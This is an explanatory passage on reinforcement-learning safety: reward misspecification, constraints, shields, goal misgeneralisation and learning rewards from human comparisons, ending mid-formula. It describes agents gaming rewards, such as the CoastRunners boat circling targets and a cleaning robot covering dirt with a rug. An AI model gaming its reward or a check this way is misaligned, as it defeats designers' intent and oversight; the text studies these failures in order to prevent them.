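# Human-guided reward design in place of written safety specifications, and how a plausible reward produces unsafe behaviour

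## Rewards, constraints and human guidance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever brings in more reward. Somebody has to decide what earns reward, which is easy for a board game because anyone can check who won. For driving a car, most of what people want, and nearly all of what they would call safe, is hard to put in a formula. Designers therefore often let people shape the reward instead, by demonstrating the task, saying which of two attempts they prefer, taking over when something goes wrong, or adjusting the numbers until the behaviour looks right. These practices make up human-guided reward design. However, a reward can look right to everyone who examines it and still be highest for unsafe behaviour. Ray, Achiam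 and Amodei call such rewards "seemingly-correct but misspecified" in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The standard example is a video game agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along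 the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) treats the case as reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate steps so that a distant goal is easier to learn. Shaping is harmless if it is "potential-based". Roughly, this means that every situation has a fixed number and the bonus for a move is the change in that number, so a boat that returns to where it started has gained nothing. Targets that reappear break this condition because the boat earns more reward with every lap of the lagoon.

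This early example is harmless, but researchers still open talks with it. Laidlaw (2025) did so in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, remarking that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it. People can recognise it once the boat is circling, but nobody at OpenAI had seen the problem in the scoring rule beforehand.

### What training maximises

At each step the agent is in some situation, its state, and takes an action. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. One run of a policy from start to end gives a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A reward function gives a number to each step, and the sum of those numbers over the trajectory is the return. Chance enters too (other boats move, other drivers brake), so the same policy produces different trajectories on different days. Training therefore aims at the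 expected return, the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by how likely each one is:

J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

Here π is the policy, r₀ to r_T are the rewards at each step, and E is the average. Many systems also apply a discount factor so that later rewards count for less. Training is only a search for the policy with the highest J.

The formula does not refer to what the designer had in mind. The intended objective is what the designer and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward that training uses. For the boat, the intended objective was to win the race and the proxy reward was the score.

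Each of the small test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R*, which it does not observe and which measures what the designers want. In their version of the boat race, R gives the agent 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise, while R* counts net clockwise progress around the track over 100 steps. The agent earns as much reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow as by going around the track. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to step back and forth instead of completing the race.

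Leike and colleagues raise the objection that this is unfair to the agent, since it may have no way to know that dithering is a less valid way of earning points than racing. Nothing in R alone answers that objection. They also point out that outside a test world nobody has access to R*, which exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for. The information missing from the reward has to come from somewhere else, and people are the obvious source.

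### Three places for a safety requirement

Suppose a car must reach a destination without collisions. Reaching the destination is the task, and avoiding collisions is the safety requirement. The designer can choose where to specify that requirement.

One option is to include a safety requirement in the reward as a penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this with a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. A fine that seems large can still be too small to prevent reckless driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trip pays 10. Careful driving completes three trips an hour with no collisions, and reckless driving completes six, with a 5 percent chance of a collision on each. If the fine is 50, or five trips' pay, reckless driving earns 60 − 0.3 × 50 = 45 an hour, against 30 for careful driving, so a well-trained car will drive recklessly. Careful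 driving earns more only if the fine exceeds 100, and a designer cannot calculate that threshold without knowing the 5 percent collision risk in advance.

Another option is to make the requirement a constraint, separate from the reward. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the penalty for collisions until the car meets it. Formally, the designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and sets a limit d on its expected total: E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d. A fixed rule, such as a device that cuts the power above a certain speed, is also a constraint. Penalties and constraints both still need someone to define a collision, including whether brushing a wing mirror or forcing a cyclist to swerve counts.

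The remaining option is to leave the safety requirement unwritten and rely on people's judgement. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, did this with a two-seater electric Renault on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the return was the distance the car covered before a person intervened. The reward included no collision term, map or measurement of the lane's position. The agent's inputs were images from a single camera and the car's speed and steering angle.

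With a compressed version of the camera image, the car drove the whole route without an intervention after 11 training episodes, or about 15 minutes. With raw pixels, it needed 35 episodes and still averaged one intervention every 143 metres, compared with about every 23 metres for a car that drove straight at constant speed. Behaviour counted as unsafe if it made the driver take the controls. There was also one written rule, which ended an episode if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

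The Renault had no destination, which Kendall and colleagues list as a limitation. They add that a car rewarded for distance may avoid harder manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain, because failing at a difficult junction would lose it the reward for the remaining distance. For the car with a destination, a designer might therefore collect a different kind of judgement. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses choices between pairs of simulated drives to set the weights in a reward that sums five features: closeness to the road's edge, speed, distance from lane centres, distance from other cars, and alignment with the road.

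That splits the safety requirement into a list of features, which the designer wrote, and the weight of each feature, which the comparisons determine. No feature on the list measures the distance to a pedestrian, so no set of answers could give pedestrians a weight of their own. A reward that people have shaped usually keeps some written part like this, which limits how far their judgement can shape the reward.

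Designers disagree about where to put safety partly because they mean different things by it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions. One is the dictionary's (protection from danger, risk or injury), and another is control of known dangers down to an acceptable level of risk. A third has people label situations as unsafe and requires the agent never to enter them. A fourth counts an agent as safe if it acts, reasons and generalises in line with human desires. The last requires that the agent can always get back to where it was, so that every mistake is reversible. A designer can easily express an acceptable level of risk as the limit d, and labelled situations as a rule. Most human-guided work defines safety as acting in line with human desires, which a designer has no way to specify directly.

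Rewards, constraints and human guidance can be combined. Ray and colleagues describe human-guided research as largely an attempt to avoid designing safety specifications by hand, on the grounds that hand-written ones leave out hazards or accidentally reward harm. They still argue for constraints, and point out that a cost function can be learned from human data just as well as a reward function can.

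### Three failures that look alike

At least three different faults could cause the same car crash, and they need different repairs.

The reward may be wrong, as in the example of the fine of 50. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary cleaning robot to describe two common ways this happens. The first is that the reward leaves out something important. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and any number of other things in the room. The second is that the reward is based on a poor measure of the right thing. For example, a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can get it by closing its eyes.

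Learning from a reward can be dangerous even when the reward is right. A car with a perfectly chosen penalty for collisions still has to learn which actions cause them, and the most direct way to learn is by colliding. Leike and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on an island that breaks if it enters the water. R and R* were identical, and the agent also received its distance from the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, which did no harm because the robot was simulated. Neither algorithm had a mechanism for using the distance information, so both ignored it.

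An agent may also generalise badly even when the reward is right and training goes smoothly. The usual demonstration is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent has to dodge enemies and collect a coin, which by default is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places after training, and agents ran competently to the end of the level and missed it. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it ran past the coin when the coin was not at the end. The agent collected the relocated coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent, and the small difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

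The fix in CoinRun did not change the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level during training was enough for an agent to collect coins placed anywhere.

One can distinguish a wrong reward from bad generalisation fairly easily, at least after the fact, by checking the return on the bad run. The boat in the lagoon has a high return, while the CoinRun agent that misses the coin has a low one, so the CoinRun reward function scores the failure correctly. Leike and colleagues add that an agent that fails under a correct reward has an incentive to improve, whereas a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This seems right, but the incentive to improve can be missing during training. If the coin is at the end of every CoinRun training level, an agent that runs to the end already gets the maximum reward,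 and more training on the same levels will not teach it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

These failures are also harder to separate when the reward comes from people. A designer who can ask a person to judge some drives, but not all of them, has to extrapolate from the judgements available. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate category of problem, in which the objective is impractical to evaluate often. A reward model, meaning a reward function fitted to human judgements, may correctly score every drive that people judged but score other drives badly. The reward model has then failed to generalise, but the effect on the car is the same as that of any other wrong reward, because training will exploit the errors.

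Human-guided reward design addresses wrong rewards. A perfect reward would not have fixed the CoinRun agent's behaviour, because the agent needed more varied levels. Dangerous trial and error is relevant, though, because people can judge only what they see. To teach a car by example that collisions are bad, someone has to let one happen, simulate one, or step in before it does. The safety driver in the Renault stepped in, which protected the car, but Kendall and colleagues note that as the car drives better, people intervene less often and it has less to learn from.

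## Deciding whether to write the safety requirement down

The safety driver in the Renault could take the wheel without first defining unsafe driving. A designer who wants a written requirement needs that definition before training starts, and nobody has a good definition for much of what people care about.

"Harm" is probably the hardest term to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for written specifications but acknowledges how hard it would be to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world, often in complicated ways, so a formal rule would need a very detailed world model. The designer could forbid only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, and people would still disagree about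 borderline cases.

Most bad driving does not end in a crash, so a cost function that counts only crashes would miss it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that a designer can easily reward a car for reaching its destination quickly, but would struggle to design a cost function that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtake. Such a function also takes a lot of computation, because the risk of an overtake depends on every vehicle and pedestrian nearby, and a detailed simulator has to account for them all. Judgements of safety vary from person to person as well. Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows the limit on total cost, and use feedback to learn which events should count towards it.

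Sometimes the designer cannot identify the danger. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, write their safety rules by hand and acknowledge that this requires prior knowledge of the unsafe elements in the environment, as do most existing approaches. The cleaning robot's designer, who thought of the vase but forgot the electrical sockets, lacked that knowledge.

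A definition that works in one setting may be useless in another. Dalrymple and colleagues would require a self-driving car to obey traffic rules and cause no physical harm, and would limit how dangerous an automated drug researcher's molecules can be. A general-purpose assistant has no such narrow job, so its specification may have to rely on broad definitions of harm, which are the hardest to write.

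### Whether most of the field leaves safety unwritten

These difficulties might suggest that most research on safe reinforcement learning avoids written requirements. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) make a similar-sounding claim in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, that most approaches rely on "reward engineering", which means adjusting the reward until the agent behaves. They cite surveys from 2014 and 2015.

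Reward engineering does not leave safety entirely unwritten. A penalty of 50 per collision, for example, requires a written definition of a collision and omits only how many collisions are acceptable.

Later surveys also show that explicit limits are common in the field. Gu and colleagues report that researchers often model safe reinforcement learning as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a reinforcement-learning problem in terms of states, actions, the probabilities of what happens next, and rewards. The constrained version adds cost functions with limits on their totals. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is entirely about such formulations, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) builds on them. Technical papers usually start with explicit limits too.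 *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, takes a reward function, a cost function and a threshold as given, and then looks for the best policy that can be learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories.

So the claim is wrong about safe reinforcement learning in general. It fits the human-guided research that Ray and colleagues describe much better.

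However, researchers who use a constraint have often not written it themselves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) lists the usual formulation's reliance on cost values from the simulator as a limitation. A benchmark includes a definition of danger, but an engineer working with a real car is not given one. Research on constrained methods is therefore good evidence that algorithms can meet a written requirement, but weak evidence that people can write the right one.

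### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Applied to a car, with invented examples, the scale looks like this:

| Level | What defines safety | For a car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The reward is speed alone |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, using intuition and preference | People watch drives and pick the safer one |
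| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | "Drive considerately" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | Never exceed 50 km/h |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks linking its terms to the world | "Never hit a pedestrian", with a network that recognises pedestrians |
| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and people audit | A rulebook checked clause by clause |
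| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of causing harm on the road |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context | No example exists |

Human judges are at level 1, one step above no specification. Dalrymple and colleagues are wary of using a reward model in place of those judges, because the data are usually consistent with more than one reward function and people usually cannot interpret the fitted model. Level 2 covers the written rules that companies give to chatbots.

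This ranking depends on the condition "if it succeeded". A level 6 definition of harm that leaves out cyclists could easily be worse than a group of attentive judges. The scale is more useful for showing that a designer has options between asking people and formalising ethics. Engineers routinely write level 3 rules, for example to keep a robot or a drone inside a safe region. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts also helps. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but a designer can define a minimum distance between the car and anything solid.

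Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification be one a system can satisfy completely, because this relieves the pressure to optimise further. If a car is rewarded for driving that looks safe, it may always be able to increase its reward by driving in a way that looks slightly safer. With a minimum-distance rule, the car gains nothing more once it keeps the required distance.

### Shields

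The most direct use of a written rule is to block any action that would break it. A program called a shield does this by sitting between the agent and its environment and removing dangerous actions from the agent's choices, including during training.

Jansen and colleagues built shields for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. The rule was that the ghosts should not catch the player. To apply it, they first counted how often ghosts made each move in small mazes and turned the counts into probabilities. They then built a model of the game containing only positions, leaving out points because the shield does not need them. This reduced the number of possible states from roughly 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². Finally, they used a model checker, a program that calculates exactly what can happen in such a model, to find the lowest achievable risk of capture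 over the next ten steps for each available move.

The shield allows a move if

δ × (risk of this move) ≤ (risk of the safest move).

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. If the safest move carries a 1 percent risk and δ is 0.5, the shield allows moves with a risk of up to 2 percent. With δ at 1 it allows only the safest moves, and with δ at 0 it blocks nothing. Because the shield compares each move's risk with that of the safest move, it always allows at least one move, even when every move is bad.

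Over 300 training episodes on the smallest maze, with one ghost, the win rate was 84 percent with a shield and 4 percent without. With two ghosts, the rates were 40 and 4 percent, and with three, 7 and 1 percent. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won, although the shielded one scored much better. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 percent.

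A shield's calculation of risk assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that keeps choosing the riskiest permitted move can therefore end up in much more danger than the risk calculated for any single move. The calculation's accuracy also depends on how accurately the ghosts are modelled. The rule took one sentence to write, and nearly all the work went into predicting how the ghosts would move. A shield for a car would need to predict what other drivers will do.

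Some rules also depend on what happened earlier, whereas the usual cost function depends only on the current state and action. Omi and colleagues handle these rules with a finite-state machine, a small program that tracks which stage the agent has reached. In a world modelled on the game Minecraft, touching lava is unsafe until the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, because after that it could build a bridge. The safeguard penalises the agent for breaking the current stage's rule but doesn't block the action.

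### A limit on expected cost

Most constrained methods put a limit on the average and let the agent learn how to stay under it. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Standard training methods maximise a single number, so the limit has to become part of that number. The usual tool is the Lagrangian:

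L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost lowers L. We can imagine an opponent who chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_r. A designer who maximises L against this opponent therefore solves the original problem of finding the highest-return policy that respects the limit.

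In practice the algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains the policy for a while on the reward r − λc, and then it measures the expected cost and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d)).

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. If η is zero, the weight stays constant and the method is a fixed penalty.

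Suppose a car can drive fast, earning 10 per trip with a collision probability of 0.02, or slowly, earning 8 with a probability of 0.001. With a penalty p for each collision, fast driving is worth 10 − 0.02p and slow driving 8 − 0.001p. Slow driving is worth more if 0.019p is greater than 2, so p has to exceed about 105. If fares change and fast driving earns 14, the gap in earnings grows to 6 and the penalty has to exceed about 316. A designer who had set it at 150, well above the first threshold, would now get a car that drives fast. A limit of 0.005 on the collision probability rules out fast driving both before and after the fare change.

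This is the usual argument for constraints, but the best policy under a constraint may have to be random, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In this example, a car that drives fast on a randomly chosen 21 percent of its trips has an average collision probability of 0.005, which meets the limit, and earns about 8.42 per trip instead of 8.

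Updating λ each round produces the same mixture. With a step size of 1,000, λ starts at zero and rises by 15 each round while the car drives fast. After eight rounds it reaches 120, slow driving becomes the better choice, and λ falls by 4 a round until fast driving is better again. From then on, there are roughly four slow rounds for every fast one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on why the designer chose 0.005. That figure may suit someone responsible for a whole fleet, but a passenger on one of the fast trips faces a 2 percent chance of a crash. A designer who objects needs a different constraint. Ray and colleagues list several, including a separate limit for each state and a limit on the average cost of the worst outcomes.

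### Limits compared with penalties

Ray and colleagues prefer constraints to a fixed penalty because a designer cannot work out the right penalty before training, as with the fine of 50, and because the agent may learn nothing if the penalty is too large.

Ray and colleagues also argue that a fixed trade-off does nothing to keep the agent safe while it learns, even if the final policy is safe. They think constraints solve this problem too, but this seems too optimistic. Omi and colleagues object that methods based on constrained Markov decision processes do not minimise the number of violations during learning. If the penalty weight λ starts at zero, it rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so some violations must happen before the penalty takes effect. Ray and colleagues themselves accept that the framework does not specify how to explore safely.

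The objection to penalties also applies outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe training a neural network under the requirement that at least half its parameters be zero. Finding a penalty that gave roughly the right result took seven full training runs, while a constrained method could do it in one. They also prove that sometimes no penalty works. In their one-variable example, every weight below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives one that goes further than the limit requires and so does worse on the objective than necessary. The car example has the same structure, since any penalty below 105 produces only fast driving and any penalty above 105 produces only slow driving.

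Ramirez and colleagues also argue that writing the requirement down improves accountability. Anyone who reads the specification can see when a company raises its limit on unsafe responses from a chatbot. An engineer who lowers a penalty weight may produce the same effect, but the change looks like routine tuning.

Roy and colleagues tested how much harder it becomes to find suitable penalty weights as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off lava 99 percent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 percent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, in every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven runs met it, and several also did well at the task. With two requirements, 2 of 49 runs met both and did well at the task. With three, none of 343 did. Grid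 search is a crude way to choose weights, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge would help, but the trend is still worth taking seriously.

Roy and colleagues instead make each cost 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not. The average cost is then the frequency of the event, so a designer can write "on lava at most 1 percent of the time" and use that number as the limit. With other kinds of cost function, it can be hard to choose a sensible limit. They mention a project that had to train an unconstrained agent first to find one.

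Constraints also caused problems. When Roy and colleagues set an impossible requirement (never touch the ground), the multiplier grew until learning collapsed, so they rescaled the multipliers to keep them bounded. With five requirements, the agent satisfied all of them but did not pursue the goal. The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes and letting its multiplier strengthen the main reward. The agent then did the task and met every requirement. The method also worked with four requirements in a larger world with buildings and uneven ground, though training took up to 50 million steps.

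All of these requirements concern events that a game engine can detect perfectly. The results show that an agent can learn to meet the frequencies a designer states for those events, but they cannot show whether the designer listed the right events.

### When the written rule is wrong

A cost function can be just as bad a proxy as a reward. Suppose a self-driving car has a limit on its own collisions and earns more reward by arriving early. It can cut in so sharply that the drivers behind brake and hit one another. The car itself hasn't collided with anything, so it satisfies the constraint and still earns the extra reward. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A proxy for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when an agent optimises against the proxy.

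Ray and colleagues report the same criticism of their own approach, that people using constraints still have to state what they want, but in the cost function instead of the reward. They answer in part that prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is little use for another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They call this a conjecture, and it seems reasonable for prohibitions that plain.

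The criticism seems right, but it applies at least as strongly to leaving the requirement unwritten. Someone reading the car's cost function can notice that it omits crashes between other cars, but the same omission is much harder to find in a reward model.

A small experiment shows what a written cost can do when the designer already knows the loophole. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, put a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The proxy reward came from a sensor that counted cells with no visible dirt. The robot could carry dirt to the bin, as intended, or cover it with a rug, which raised the sensor's count just as much. An agent trained on this reward delivered no dirt to the bin and covered two patches.

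Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or ending an episode still holding dirt. Covering a patch earned 1 from the sensor, so its net reward was now −1. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Both agents finished with the same sensor reading, 23 out of 24, so the proxy alone was not enough to tell them apart.

In this world, the sensor's total gain always equals the deliveries plus the cost, because the robot can remove dirt from the sensor's view only by delivering it, covering it or holding on to it. The second agent had a total gain of 3, with 2 deliveries and a cost of 1. It covered nothing, so the cost must be a patch it picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes the final policy as free of that behaviour.

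The experiment is weak evidence for constraints in general. It used one fixed layout and a fixed penalty of the kind that Ramirez and colleagues criticise, and no limit was in force. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the demonstrations dropped out of the agent's memory, and its performance fell back towards that of the first agent. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Above all, Osei knew both ways of cheating when writing the cost function, while the designer of a real system often learns of the loophole from the agent's behaviour.

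### Which requirements to write

A requirement should be written down if an instrument can detect a violation and the people affected would agree that it was one. Limits on speed, contact with a person and entry into a forbidden area all meet both conditions. If a single violation would be intolerable, the designer should block the action with a shield or a fixed rule, because a limit on an average permits some violations. If some risk is unavoidable, a limit on how often violations occur is better than a penalty, for the reasons given by Roy et al. and Ramirez et al. A penalty is still reasonable for a preference the designer is willing to trade away, such as saving fuel, and Ramirez et al. do not object to that use.

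Human guidance suits requirements that people can recognise but cannot define. For example, whether a lane change was aggressive depends on the gap, the weather and what the other driver was doing, so a written threshold for any one of these would often be wrong. Designers can also combine human guidance with a written requirement by having people label the unsafe moments and writing a limit on how often they may happen.

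A designer who writes a requirement down has to maintain it. Someone must choose and defend the limit, keep the sensor accurate, model the other road users if there is a shield, and add the missing clause when the agent finds a gap. Leaving a requirement to human guidance means choosing whose judgement counts and collecting their judgements for as long as the system keeps changing. It also means showing those people the situations in which the requirement matters. For collisions, these situations are dangerous and almost never occur in ordinary drives.

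## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

A common way to collect people's judgements is to show them two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. In preference-based reward learning, the designer fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to the answers and trains the agent to maximise the reward it predicts. Researchers had tried this on small problems before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to video games and simulated robots. Most later work starts from the paper's procedure.

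### The procedure

1. The agent acts, more or less at random to begin with, and the program records what it does.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each one or two seconds long.
3. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program throws away the "can't tell" answers.
4. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
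5. The agent trains to maximise the predicted reward. Its behaviour changes, and the program goes back to step 2 with new clips.

Step 4 needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

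P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the difference is 0, the model predicts an even split. It predicts that people will choose the clip with the higher sum 73 percent of the time if the difference is 1, and 88 percent of the time if it is 2.

To fit the reward model, the program minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the answers:

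loss = − Σ [ μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A) ]

The sum is over all the pairs. If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If they called it a tie, both are ½. When the model scores A 1 higher than B, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. A surprising answer therefore changes the model more than an expected one.

The model therefore learns how much better A is from how often people disagree about it. A perfectly consistent judge would reveal only the order of the options, which is sometimes not enough. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives the example of a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, against a safe action worth 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the win were only 9. In both cases, such a judge comparing outcomes ranks the win above the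 safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the judge's answers don't determine which action is better.

Real judges also make plain mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that any answer was random. With this assumption, a wrong click on a pair whose predicted rewards differ by 10 adds about 3 to the loss instead of about 10. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

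### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agents never received the true reward, and the researchers blacked out the score on the game screens. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task. They took three to five seconds per pair, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

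On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although each result with human judges comes from a single run. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. Agents learned something on most games, but on Qbert the agent trained with human judges never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40 percent fewer answers from a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

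The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips in under an hour by making 900 comparisons themselves. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

Going back to step 2 mattered a lot. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played the same rally over and over.

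### What has changed since

The Bradley–Terry formula has hardly changed. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) still uses it, adding only a factor β that multiplies the rewards and represents how reliably a judge picks the better clip.

Some methods now skip the reward model. Contrastive preference learning, which Lin and Brown use, replaces the predicted rewards in the formula with the policy's own log-probabilities. Training then makes the actions in preferred clips more likely, without a separate round of reinforcement learning. This removes one source of trouble, but errors in the judgements still reach the policy, and the designer has no reward function to inspect.

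Researchers have also applied the method to language models, where a "clip" is usually a single response, and to datasets that mix answers from many people with different goals. They also disagree about what people are judging when they compare two clips. This dispute, discussed below, probably matters most for safety.

### Comparisons, demonstrations and ratings

A designer could ask people for demonstrations instead of comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is close to optimal. But someone has to be able to do the task, and people are poor at controlling robots with many joints and a shape nothing like a human body.

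Comparisons require less of people, but people can only compare what the agent happens to do. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so early on there is little good driving to prefer, whereas a demonstration would have shown passing from the start. The human judges worked around this by favouring any progress towards passing, which was in effect unintentional reward shaping. Their agent beat one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm.

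A comparison shows only which of two clips is better, not how good either one is, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. They also ran a test without people, in which a reward model learned from the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither method was reliably better.

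Newer evidence is more favourable to ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which people rated clips from simulated control tasks and generally did not find it difficult. They often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar returns under the task's written reward. They may have cared about something the written reward left out, which is what asking people is meant to capture, or they may have been inconsistent.

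Christiano and colleagues compromised on clip length because longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. Single frames worked much less well than clips.

The choice of judge also affects the learned reward. OpenAI warns that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like. Christiano and colleagues had their contractors play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Knox and colleagues tested their participants' understanding of the task and excluded anyone who did badly or who preferred driving a van into a sheep to not doing so. Such exclusions are reasonable in an experiment, but a designer who discards unusual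 answers is deciding whose preferences count. A larger dataset does not correct a judge's systematic errors either. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, notes that failing to model such errors could lead to poor inferences about what people prefer.

### Reward collected or quality of decisions

A two-second clip of a car may end just before a crash, and Knox and colleagues use a case like this to question the standard formula. One clip shows a car driving fast towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit. The other shows a car that was about to crash but ends up with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

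The standard formula predicts the opposite. It assumes that people compare partial returns, the reward collected during each clip. If a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash has a reward of −100, the first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −5, so the formula gives a 99 percent chance that people prefer the car heading for the wall.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is the clip's regret, the amount by which the agent's choices reduced the best return it could still get. If chance plays no part,

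regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)),

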